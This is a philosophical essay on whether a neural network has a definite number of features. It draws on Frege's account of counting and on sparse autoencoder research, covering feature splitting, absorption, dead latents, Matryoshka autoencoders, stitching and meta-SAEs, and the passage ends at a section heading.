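# Conceptual relativity, quantifier variance and the number of features in a neural network

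## Features, sparse autoencoders and what it takes to count

A neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, and then into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks arrive at their outputs, usually describe these lists in terms of features, which are properties or variables that the network represents. One feature might be "this text is in Arabic script." To find features, researchers often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, on these numbers to produce a list of candidates. The question of whether such a list can have a right length resembles an older one in philosophy. Hilary Putnam argued, under the name of conceptual relativity, that equally correct descriptions of one situation can differ over how many objects there are. Defenders of a related thesis, quantifier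 variance, hold that "there is" can have several meanings, none better than the others for describing what exists.

The difficulty with features arises even in a very small network. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer language model whose main processing block has 512 neurons. They trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on that block. The smallest produced a list of 512 items, the one they examined most closely 4,096, another 16,384 and the largest 131,072. They call the items on every list "features", though the network was the same each time. Which of these numbers, if any, is the number of features in the network?

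### Activation vectors and superposition

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called its activation vector. In the one-layer model this list has 512 entries, one for each neuron, and the model computes a new list for every token (a word or part of a word). The list gives the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed combination of neurons, each with a positive, negative or zero weight.

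Many of this model's 512 neurons respond to several unrelated things, so counting neurons does not count features. One neuron fires on a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than the layer has dimensions by using directions that are not all at right angles. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. Superposition causes interference, because when one feature is active, features in neighbouring directions look slightly active too. The network can tolerate this if each feature occurs rarely, since interfering features are then seldom active together.

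In one experiment in *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network on made-up data to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

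The experimenters can say how many features this toy model represents because they put five features into the data and can measure the length of the vector the network assigns to each. Elhage and colleagues therefore call superposition the "ground truth" of the toy model, not merely a useful way of interpreting it. Nobody has a comparable list of the features in the ordinary text used to train a language model.

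### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition is right, each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a very large set, and the task is to recover that set. The assumption that only a few directions are active at once makes this possible, although there are more unknown amounts than entries in the vector. Even with that assumption, the exact problem is intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues chose the sparse autoencoder as an approximation, partly because it scales to large amounts of data. They also had a reason that matters for counting features, which is that a stronger algorithm might extract features that are recoverable from the activations in principle but that the network has no means of using.

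Write *x* for an activation vector with *n* entries (512 in this case) and *m* for the number of units in the autoencoder. These units are its latents, and the whole set of them is its dictionary. The encoder computes

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

*E* is a table of learned weights with *m* rows, one for each latent, and multiplying by it scores how well the vector matches each row. The vector *b* is a learned baseline, subtracted from every input. The vector *c* gives each latent its own offset, which in practice works as a threshold. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The outcome, *f*, is a list of *m* numbers, and after training most of them are zero on any given input. The decoder then tries to rebuild the original:

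x̂ = Df + b

*D* has *m* columns, each a direction of length one in activation space. Entry *i* of *f* fixes how much of column *i* goes into the sum, and *x̂* is the reconstruction. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average, over about 8 billion activation vectors, of this quantity:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the vector and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how much accuracy the autoencoder should give up for fewer active latents. Ideally, the penalty would be the number of active latents, known as L0, but that number changes in jumps, and training needs a quantity that changes smoothly. The penalty uses the sum of the activations instead. The columns of *D* must have length one because training could otherwise lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking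 every activation and stretching every column to match.

Training changes *E*, *D*, *b* and *c*, but the experimenter fixes the dictionary size *m* beforehand. The numbers from 512 to 131,072 are the sizes that Bricken and colleagues picked, which were 1, 8, 32 and 256 times the number of neurons.

Counting the latents that still fire after training does not give an obvious natural number, because Bricken and colleagues treated silent latents as wasted capacity and tried to revive them. At four points in training, they looked for latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps and reset them towards inputs that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. Accuracy does not give an obvious stopping point either. When they replaced the block's activations with reconstructions from the dictionary of 4,096 latents, the model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the block provides, and with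 131,072 latents it kept 94.5%. They expected each further gain to take more and more latents.

### Three things called a feature

Features are hard to count largely because the word "feature" refers to different things. In the case of Arabic script, it can mean a property of the input, since whether a text is in Arabic script doesn't depend on any network. It can mean a direction in the language model's activation space, along which the activation vector shifts when the model processes such text. It can also mean latent 3450 in the dictionary of 4,096, which is part of the autoencoder, not the language model.

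The latent is highly selective for the property, but the two do not match exactly. Arabic script accounts for 0.13% of the tokens in the data and 81% of the tokens on which latent 3450 fires (98% where it fires strongly). The latent also misses some Arabic. In Bricken and colleagues' random examples, it did not fire on the prefix "al-", the definite article, but a different latent did. At least four latents in this dictionary together represent Arabic and related scripts, so one property corresponds to several latents.

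Latents also don't correspond one-to-one with directions, because each latent has two sets of weights. Its row in the encoder determines when it fires, and its column in the decoder determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated the work on another one-layer model, found that the two typically point about 60 degrees apart. Bricken and colleagues treat the decoder column as the latent's direction, which is a sensible convention.

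Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, use terms from the philosophy of mind to draw a related distinction between a representation's content and its vehicle. The content is the external condition that it represents, such as a curve or positive sentiment. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries this content, such as a neuron or a direction. They point out that "what does the model represent?" and "what does the representing?" are separate research questions. The number of vehicles can also differ from the number of contents, since two vehicles can carry the same content.

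That still leaves open which properties of the input are features *of the network*. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The broadest counts any function of the input as a feature. But this would give "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" the same standing as "cat" and "car", even though they seem to be mere mixtures. Another counts only properties that people can understand, which would exclude anything a network has discovered that people don't yet understand. The third, which they had in mind while writing, is that a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Curves qualify because curve detectors appear repeatedly in capable vision models.

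They admit that this last definition is slightly circular, and they did not want to commit to it. It also has a gap that matters especially for counting. It yields a number only if the list of properties with dedicated neurons stops growing at some size of network. If every larger network dedicates neurons to finer properties than the one before, no size is "sufficiently large" to fix the list.

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of "feature" since. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four current uses of the word: individual neurons, linear directions, dictionary elements (in effect, latents), and the components of circuits, which are subnetworks that researchers think are responsible for a particular behaviour. They themselves define a feature purely geometrically, as any subspace of a representation space, and require further evidence to establish whether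 it means anything. They contrast these approaches with causal representation learning, a neighbouring field that assumes that some true set of underlying factors generated the data and studies when those factors can be recovered.

These usages give very different totals for the one-layer model. There are 512 neurons, infinitely many directions and subspaces, and as many dictionary elements as the experimenter asked for. If true underlying factors exist, there is presumably a definite number of them, but nobody knows it. Joshi and colleagues add that a trained autoencoder is evidence that the activations have a sparse description, but not that they have only one.

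### What counting needs

The German logician Gottlob Frege built his account of number around a problem of this kind. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (1884, translated by J. L. Austin), Frege (1978) points out that you can weigh a stone without further instructions, but if I hand you a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, you need to know whether to count cards, complete packs or honour cards. The same pile may be one pack and 52 cards. Frege concluded that a statement of number is an assertion about a concept, so "There are 52" is about the concept *card in this pile*, not the pile taken by itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* gives a similar example, in which one body of soldiers is 1 army, 5 divisions and 20 regiments.

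Frege held that a finite number can belong to a concept only if the concept isolates what falls under it in a definite way and does not allow arbitrary division into parts of the same kind. No finite number belongs to the concept *red*, because a red thing can be cut up in any number of ways and the pieces are still red. The concept *card* does not allow such division, since half a card is not a card. Philosophers now call a noun that makes counting possible a sortal. In *Sortals*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Freund and Grandy (2025) set out several roles that philosophers have given such terms, including singling out a thing and fixing when it is the same as or different from another. Frege had already required the second of these, holding that to use a sign for an object, we need a criterion for deciding whether some *b* is the same as *a*, even if we cannot always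 apply it.

Both requirements are visible when one writes a number out in logic. "There are exactly two Fs" becomes

∃x∃y(x ≠ y & Fx & Fy & ∀z(Fz → (z = x ∨ z = y)))

The formula means that there is an *x* and there is a *y*, they are not the same thing, both are F, and anything that is F is one or the other. A single F would satisfy the formula without "x ≠ y", and the formula would mean "at least two" without the final clause. It contains no numerals, only "there is", "every", identity and the concept F. Larger numbers need more variables but no new ideas. Stating in this way that there are exactly 4,096 Fs takes about 8.4 million clauses of the form "x ≠ y".

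"Latent in this dictionary" trivially satisfies all of those clauses. Each latent has an index number, and different numbers mean different latents. Features of a network have no such index, so we have to choose a criterion for when two features are the same. Bricken and colleagues faced this choice when they trained a second model from a different random start and asked whether the same features had formed. One can compare when two latents fire or which next tokens they make more likely. The Arabic latents from the two models have a correlation of 0.91 on the first measure and 0.23 on the second. Another pair, both of which fire on an abbreviation for the journal PLOS ONE, has a correlation of 0.98 on the first measure and a negative correlation on the second.

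Bricken and colleagues have a good explanation for the mismatch. Most of the disagreement concerns tokens that the models already gave very low probability, and when they weighted the effects by the tokens that actually come next, the two ways of comparing features largely agreed. Even so, identity doesn't come in degrees as correlation does, so anyone who wants a total has to choose how strongly two features must correlate to count as the same feature.

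It is also unclear whether "feature" behaves like "card" or like "red". Larger dictionaries often replace one broad latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. If each narrower latent is an equally good candidate for representing a feature, and the splitting never ends, then "feature" fails Frege's test and no finite number belongs to it, but it may pass if the splitting eventually stops.

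Frege didn't think this made number subjective. He remarked that we choose which stretch of water to call the North Sea, but the sea is still objective. A botanist who reports how many petals a flower has is stating a fact. Once someone has asked for the number of cards in a deck, 52 is the only right answer. So the fact that a count depends on a concept is not enough reason to doubt that networks have a definite number of features. Researchers may just not have said yet what they are counting. Putnam's conceptual relativity is more radical because it concerns the notions of object and existence themselves.

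### Composed of features, or described by them

Bricken and colleagues recognized that their method did not settle whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They did not take a side, but they did find that for a typical latent from the first model, the best match in the second had an activation correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They took this to suggest that features have some existence beyond individual models.

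But the two models had the same design and training text, so a shared latent could reflect the text more than anything the models do with it. Bricken and colleagues tested for this by randomly shuffling the model's weights and training an autoencoder on the result. It still produced latents, many tied to single tokens, and these had a higher median score than the trained model's latents on an automated test of how well a written explanation predicts a latent's activity. Human inspection favoured the trained model. I think evidence to which the autoencoder could not have been fitted would be more telling, and there is some.

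Training an autoencoder does not use information about how its latents affect the language model's predictions. Yet when Bricken and colleagues subtracted the Arabic latent's contribution from the activations, the model got worse at predicting Arabic script, and when they fixed the latent at a high value, the model began to produce Arabic script. The latent's direction therefore affects the model's output. A direction for a narrower or broader feature might affect it too, so these results are better evidence that the features on a list are real than that the list is the only correct one.

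They were just as cautious about the number of features. They described some theories of superposition on which finding the "correct number of features" may not be a well-posed problem, for instance because some features form continuous families that no finite set of single directions uniquely describes. On other theories, there is a true number, and dictionaries of different sizes show the same features at coarser or finer resolution.

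## Why a larger dictionary lists more features

A larger dictionary lists more features partly because it has room for things that a smaller one leaves out. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model. The two larger dictionaries contained a group of latents for earthquakes, but none of the nearest latents in the smallest dictionary seemed related to earthquakes. Even the largest dictionary was incomplete, since Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them.

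Whether a concept gets its own latent depends heavily on how common it is. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. In each dictionary, a concept was more likely than not to have a latent if its frequency in the training text was above a rough threshold. That threshold was consistently a little below one divided by the number of working latents. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion working latents to be likely to include a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

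We would expect this if the network had a long but definite list of features, and each dictionary included the most common ones, with larger dictionaries also including rarer ones. But a dictionary without a latent for a particular feature may still capture the same information through a combination of other latents. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to specify New York City. A larger dictionary that adds a New York City latent may therefore not capture anything new.

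Many of a smaller dictionary's latents vanish or respond to different things in a larger one, because of the objective that the autoencoder minimizes. Discovery alone would keep the old latents and add new ones, so it can't be the only cause of the longer list.

### Splitting

The standard example of feature splitting is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. In the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the dictionary of 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to fire on every token in base64 strings. The dictionary of 4,096 latents had three that together covered those tokens, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

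One of the three fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. They promote largely the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. It joins neighbouring digits into one token, so one digit token seldom directly follows another. The third latent had no obvious rule until the researchers decoded the strings and found that it responds to base64 that encodes ASCII (ordinary readable text). Nobody was looking for that distinction, so at least some of the narrower latents track real differences in what the model predicts.

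A latent can add only one direction to the reconstruction, in varying amounts. If the activation vectors for base64 letters and base64 digits differ a little, a single base64 latent has to point between the two, and the difference remains as reconstruction error. With more latents available, training can remove this error in two ways. It can keep the base64 latent and add one latent for whatever is peculiar to letters and another for whatever is peculiar to digits, so that two latents fire on each token. Or it can replace the base64 latent with one latent for letters and one for digits, with the shared part built into both directions. The reconstruction is equally good either way, but the broad latent disappears because the second solution has fewer active latents and so a lower sparsity penalty.

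The same thing happens in large models. A San Francisco latent in the smallest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary corresponds to two latents in the middle one and eleven in the largest.

Bricken and colleagues traced latents for mathematical and scientific text across three dictionaries of different sizes. The pattern was "more complex than a tree", because latents at one size both split and merged to form the latents at the next. This makes it harder to derive the smaller dictionary's list from the larger one's than it would be if latents only split.

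### Composition

Merging happens because the sparsity penalty also favours joining independent features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colours (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). A dictionary of six latents can describe every coloured shape by using one latent for the colour and one for the shape. A dictionary of nine can have a latent for each combination, so that a blue square activates only the "blue square" latent instead of two latents.

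The saving is easy to work out if the directions are perpendicular and each feature has strength 1. Write *c* for the direction for blue and *s* for the direction for square, both of length one. The activation vector for a blue square is

x = c + s

The six-latent dictionary rebuilds it as 1·c + 1·s. The error is zero, and the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations, is 1 + 1 = 2 (before multiplying by λ). In the nine-latent dictionary, the blue square latent points halfway between *c* and *s*. Its column must have length one, so the column is (c + s)/√2, and the reconstruction is

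√2 · (c + s)/√2 = c + s

The error is again zero, but the penalty is now √2, or about 1.41. An ordinary encoder can produce these activations exactly if the latent has the encoder row √2(c + s) and the offset −√2. A blue square then scores 2√2 − √2 = √2, a blue circle scores √2 − √2 = 0, and a red circle scores below zero, which ReLU turns into zero.

Since both dictionaries are perfectly accurate, any positive λ makes the list of nine better than the list of six. An experimenter who allows only six latents gets colours and shapes because there isn't room for the combinations. An experimenter who allows nine gets the combinations, and "blue" and "square" are no longer listed, although the network is the same and the longer list contains no new information about it. The advantage of the combined latents grows with the number of attributes. If every shape also came in one of three sizes, replacing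 the nine simple latents with 27 combined ones would reduce the penalty from 3 to about 1.73.

Composition does have a disadvantage when a combination is missing from the training data. If blue triangles never occurred there, the six simple latents could still describe one, but a dictionary of combinations would have no latent for it. The objective doesn't penalize this, because it only measures performance on the training data. In real text most combinations are rare, so training will probably assign latents to the common ones first.

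The same arithmetic applies to splitting, with "base64" in place of the colour and "letter" or "digit" in place of the shape. The features are related differently, though, because being a base64 digit is a way of being base64, while being square is not a way of being blue. The decoder column records only the sum of the two directions, so the column alone is not enough to tell whether a narrow latent is a kind of something broader or a mixture of two independent things. Leask and colleagues devised two methods, stitching and meta-SAEs, for examining this in real dictionaries.

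Many newer autoencoders have no L1 penalty and instead fix the number of latents that may be active. Training still rewards using one latent in place of two, because another latent can then be active.

### Absorption

Sometimes a larger dictionary still contains the broad latent, but that latent doesn't fire everywhere it should. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) introduced the term "absorption" for cases in which a general latent fails to fire because a more specific one fires in its place. The paper's main example is a latent that fires on most tokens starting with S but not on "short".

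Let *g* be the direction for "starts with S" and *h* the direction for "short", again perpendicular and of length one. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, so the activation vector for "short" is g + h, and for any other S word, leaving aside its other features, it is *g*. Chanin and colleagues consider a family of solutions indexed by a number δ between 0 and 1:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
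|---|---|---|
| "Starts with S" latent | g − δh | g |
| "Short" latent | h | h + δg |

With δ = 0, each latent fires as its label suggests, so both fire on "short". As δ rises, the general latent fires on "short" only with strength 1 − δ, and the specific latent supplies the missing part of *g*. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)g + (h + δg), which equals g + h for every δ, so the error stays at zero. The activations add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls from 2 at δ = 0 to 1 at δ = 1, where the general latent no longer fires on "short".

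That calculation lets the "short" column grow longer than one. If the column's length is fixed at one, its activation must rise to compensate, and the penalty is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²). This falls from 2 to about 1.41 as δ goes from 0 to 1, just as it did for the blue square. In both versions, more absorption means a lower penalty, provided "short" occurs in the data.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features in a 50-dimensional space and an autoencoder with exactly four latents. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When they changed the data so that one feature (the specific one) occurred only alongside another (the general one), the general feature's latent stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the specific feature's latent had a direction that mixed the two. Two of the four latents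 were wrong even though the dictionary was the right size, so setting the dictionary size to the true number of features does not guarantee that the autoencoder will recover them.

Their main experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. They gave the model prompts that asked for the first letter of a word. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the activation vectors to separate words starting with that letter from the rest. They then searched published dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for latents that made the same distinctions, but none did so as well as the probes.

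In one of these dictionaries, the "starts with S" latent, number 6510, had an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines how often a classifier is right when it fires with how many cases it catches, and its maximum is 1. Latent 6510 did not fire on "short", but latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, did. Latent 1085 points about a fifth as much in the probe's direction as latent 6510 does, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount in that direction.

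To check that the model used this contribution, the researchers switched off latent 1085 and measured how far the correct letter's score fell relative to the others. The effect was much larger than for any other latent. When they first removed the component along the probe's direction, the effect almost disappeared. The model therefore relied on a "starts with S" direction when it processed "short", even though the latent that seemed to represent that feature was inactive.

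The researchers found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, several hundred of them, and the rate was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The exact rates depend on cutoffs they chose by inspecting examples. They counted a case only if the general latents did not activate at all and one other latent had a far larger effect than the rest, so they probably undercounted. The first-letter task remains a standard test. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it to measure both splitting and absorption, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends it to families of concepts, with different cutoffs for absorption.

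Absorption changes how many latents one feature takes up, but doesn't by itself add latents. Covering "starts with S" completely requires latent 6510 and every word latent that has absorbed part of the feature, and a larger dictionary has more word latents.

### Why the broad latent cannot stay

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows that neither bad luck nor poor training explains why a dictionary doesn't list "starts with S" and "short" side by side. He studies the best possible solutions to the autoencoder's objective with an L1 penalty, setting aside the encoder and using whatever non-negative activations minimize that objective. He then asks what must be true of any solution that no small change can improve.

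One of the resulting conditions limits the angle θ between the directions of two latents, A and B. For each input, B's relative deviation is its activation minus its average activation over all inputs, divided by that average. This equals −1 when B is inactive. The condition is that −cos θ must lie between the lowest and highest relative deviations of B among the inputs on which A is inactive.

Now let A be "dog" and B be "labrador". All labradors are dogs, so whenever the dog latent is inactive, the labrador latent is inactive too, and the only value that occurs is −1. The condition then requires cos θ to equal 1, so the two latents point in the same direction and are one latent. No optimal dictionary therefore contains two distinct latents where one fires only when the other does.

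The absorption calculation gives some intuition for this. If the two directions are at an angle θ, moving a small amount δ of the dog direction into the labrador latent lowers the penalty on labradors by about δ(1 − cos θ), which is positive unless cos θ is 1.

Splitting and absorption are two ways to remove the same instability. Splitting replaces "dog" with a latent for each breed. In this simplified picture no dog is two breeds at once, so the latents never fire together. Absorption keeps a dog latent but confines it to dogs that have no breed latent. Dorrell describes this as splitting with an extra category for "none of the others". Latents that never fire together satisfy his condition if their directions are perpendicular, and they satisfy it at any angle if each is inactive on at least half of the inputs.

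So splitting is very weak evidence about the network. Suppose that a network has one direction for "dog" and another for "labrador", and that its later layers use both. An optimal sparse autoencoder would still not list the two side by side, because its objective rules out the pair. The broad latent would therefore be missing whether or not the network has the broad feature. Its absence doesn't show that the network has the feature, either. Showing that requires evidence from outside the dictionary's list, such as the probe for "starts with S" and the test in which removing its direction removed the effect.

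Dorrell also checked an autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. Among 3,700 sufficiently active latents, which make about 14 million ordered pairs, he found no violations on the kind of text it was trained on. He did find violations when he applied the same dictionary to French and German Wikipedia or to computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active so widely that it fired whenever a grammatical latent for words like "as" did, so the two formed a hierarchy that did not exist in the English training data. Which latents can appear on the same list therefore depends partly on the choice of text.

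The condition is necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be optimal. The theory describes an idealized autoencoder, although Chanin and colleagues' experiments show the same pattern in several practical designs.

### Dead latents and unlimited width

The size of a dictionary is only an upper limit on how many of its latents are active. Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not fire on any of 10 million sample tokens. By that test, about 2% of the latents in their smallest dictionary were dead, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 latents, but only about 12 million of them fired on the sample. It was 32 times as large as the smallest dictionary but had roughly 11 times as many active latents.

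Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents, and they did not take the slowdown as a sign that the network was running out of features. The missing London boroughs also suggest that there were more features to find. The test counts a latent as dead if it stays inactive for 10 million tokens, so a latent for something that occurs once in a billion tokens would most likely be counted as dead.

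Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would contain an idealized set of "true features". In Dorrell's analysis of the L1 objective, however, an optimal dictionary with enough latents has one for each data point. Suppose that two latents with different directions fire on some activation vector. By the triangle inequality, a third latent that points straight at that vector could reconstruct it equally well with a smaller total activation. A large enough dictionary can do this for every vector in the data.

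Data points can share a latent if they lie on the same ray, a straight line running outwards from the baseline vector *b*, because they differ only in strength. Dorrell shows that the number of latents needed depends on how many rays it takes to pass through all the data. Points within a distance λ of the baseline need no latent. In one test, he trained a dictionary of 30 latents on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents, one for each arm, ever became active.

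So the list can stop growing, and for very simple data it stops early. But activation vectors from a language model are unlikely to line up on a few rays. For Bricken and colleagues' autoencoders, the list could stop at any size up to 8 billion features, the number of vectors in their training set, and more text would raise the stopping point. In Frege's terms, red things can be divided forever, while this objective puts an end to division, but the units it ends with are more like individual occurrences than features. If a network has a set of true features, making the dictionary as large as possible is the wrong way to find it with this objective.

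### Matryoshka autoencoders

Changing the training objective changes which features a dictionary lists. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) tried to keep general and specific latents in the same dictionary. Each of their autoencoders contains several smaller ones, like a Russian nesting doll. In the main experiment, on Gemma 2 2B, the full dictionary had 65,536 latents. The first 2,048 had to reconstruct the activation vector on their own, and so did the first 6,144, the first 14,336 and the first 30,720. Training minimized the sum of the errors at all five sizes.

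This penalizes absorption. Suppose that the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes much later. If the general latent does not activate on "short", the smallest dictionary has no other latent to compensate, and its error rises. Training therefore encourages the general latent to activate on "short", leaving the specific latent to represent what is peculiar to that word.

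With an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka dictionary had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a comparably trained ordinary autoencoder. It needed an average of one latent per letter, compared with three for the ordinary dictionary. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had a latent for female words, including names. In a dictionary of 1,000, this latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents had the name latents and also a latent for female names without these gaps.

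The drawbacks were slightly worse reconstruction (70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72%) and about 50% more training time. Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption result from short-sighted training objectives, not from fundamental limits of the method. That seems right, and it supports Dorrell's point that we can learn little about the network from the fact that broad latents are missing.

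The Matryoshka method doesn't determine how many features a network has, however. The experimenter still chooses the total size and the sparsity, and must also choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries, which influence how general a latent has to be to appear in each. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing these sizes at random during training, but the experimenter then has to choose the distribution, and fixed sizes did slightly better on their tests. A specific latent can also still take over some of a general latent's cases when both fall within the same group, because every part of the objective that uses the general latent also uses the specific one. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2025 paper that builds on the method, adds that nothing guarantees that the same useful latents will reappear in another training run or at another level of sparsity.

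## What comparisons between dictionaries have found

Comparing dictionaries trained on the same network shows how much a list of features depends on how researchers made it. Leask and colleagues used such comparisons to ask whether sparse autoencoders find canonical units, meaning a set that is unique, complete and atomic. A unique set has no equally good rival, a complete set leaves nothing out, and atomic units do not divide into smaller ones. If a dictionary met all three conditions, its number of latents would be a strong candidate for the number of features in the network.

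One study trained eight dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with sizes doubling from 768 to 98,304 latents. The average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44, while the reconstruction error fell from 2.72 to 1.14. The first doubling lowered the error by 0.50 and the last by 0.07. The study also used two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

### Stitching

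Leask and colleagues first wanted to know whether a larger dictionary contains information that a smaller one lacks, or only describes the same information with more latents. Their method, called stitching, relies on the fact that a reconstruction is a sum with one term for each active latent. This makes it possible to take a latent out of one dictionary and add it to another. If the smaller dictionary has columns d₁ to d₇₆₈ and activations f₁ to f₇₆₈, adding one latent with column *e* and activation *g* gives

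x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₇₆₈d₇₆₈ + ge

Adding the new latent reduces the error if the smaller dictionary lacks what it represents. If the smaller dictionary already represents it, the sum includes it twice. For example, if an activation vector extends 3 units in some direction and each dictionary has a latent that supplies those 3 units, the combined reconstruction extends 6 units and the error rises.

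Testing every combination of latents would take far too long, so Leask and colleagues sorted the larger dictionary's latents by direction. For each one, they computed the cosine of the angle between its decoder column and every decoder column in the smaller dictionary, and kept the highest value. A cosine of 1 means that two columns point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. They called a latent "novel" if its highest cosine was below 0.7, and a "reconstruction latent" if it was above.

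Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these fires on "make sure". Its nearest neighbour in the smaller dictionary concerns words like "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is 0.35. On text where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's is 0.29 higher. By contrast, both dictionaries have a latent for the word "with", and the cosine similarity between those two latents is 0.99.

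In an earlier account of this experiment, Bussmann and Leask report that adding each latent to the smaller dictionary by itself lowered the error for 628 of the 657 novel latents and raised it for 598 of the 879 reconstruction latents. The rule therefore works very well for novel latents and less well for reconstruction latents, nearly a third of which also lowered the error. Adding all 657 novel latents together reduced the error by almost 10%, about half of the difference between the two dictionaries.

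Reconstruction latents require a second step, in which they replace latents in the smaller dictionary instead of being added to it. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of latents with a cosine similarity above 0.7 and swapped each connected group as a whole. Some groups had one latent from the smaller dictionary and two from the larger, as we would expect from splitting. In others, one latent from the larger dictionary was close to several from the smaller, which suggests composition. Most swaps raised the error when made individually, but nearly all reduced the number of active latents. By adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest, they could move gradually from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288.

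These results are evidence against completeness. The smaller dictionaries lack information that the larger ones have, so their errors don't come only from describing the right things too coarsely. But we can't conclude that the smallest dictionary is missing exactly 657 features, because a novel latent can lower the error even if it is a mixture of several features, and the number depends on the threshold. Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7, an angle of about 45 degrees, somewhat arbitrary. For Gemma 2 2B, the threshold that best fitted the data was 0.4, or about 66 degrees. Two latents 60 degrees apart would therefore count as a match in Gemma 2 2B but not in the other model.

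### Meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a sparse autoencoder, which they called a "meta-SAE", on another sparse autoencoder. Its training data were the 49,152 decoder columns of one GPT-2 dictionary, rather than activation vectors. It reconstructed each column from an average of about four of its 2,304 "meta-latents".

The latent for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The latent for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such breakdowns make sense, the researchers gave the language model GPT-4o-mini descriptions of the meta-latents active for one latent and asked it to pick that latent's description from a list of five. It chose correctly for 73% of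 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced each meta-latent's direction with the closest direction from such a dictionary and retrained the encoder, the meta-SAE did only slightly worse. This supports the idea that many latents in large dictionaries are compositions of those in small ones, like the "blue square" latent that replaces "blue" and "square".

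This is good evidence that the latents in the dictionary of 49,152 are often not atomic. It is much weaker evidence about what the atoms are, or whether there are any. The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the decoder columns, leaving almost half unexplained. Some of the remainder could be specific to Einstein and not divisible into the general properties on the list. The experimenters also chose the number of meta-latents, just as they chose the size of the original dictionary, and a smaller meta-SAE might break the 2,304 down further. Decomposing a direction also doesn't show that the network builds it from those parts when it processes a text about Einstein.

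Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of atomic features. But their experiments cover only two fairly small language models, and their largest dictionary is hundreds of times smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet. Their results can't rule out that larger models have more clearly separated features, or that much larger dictionaries behave differently. They say they are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

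### Dictionaries that differ only in their starting point

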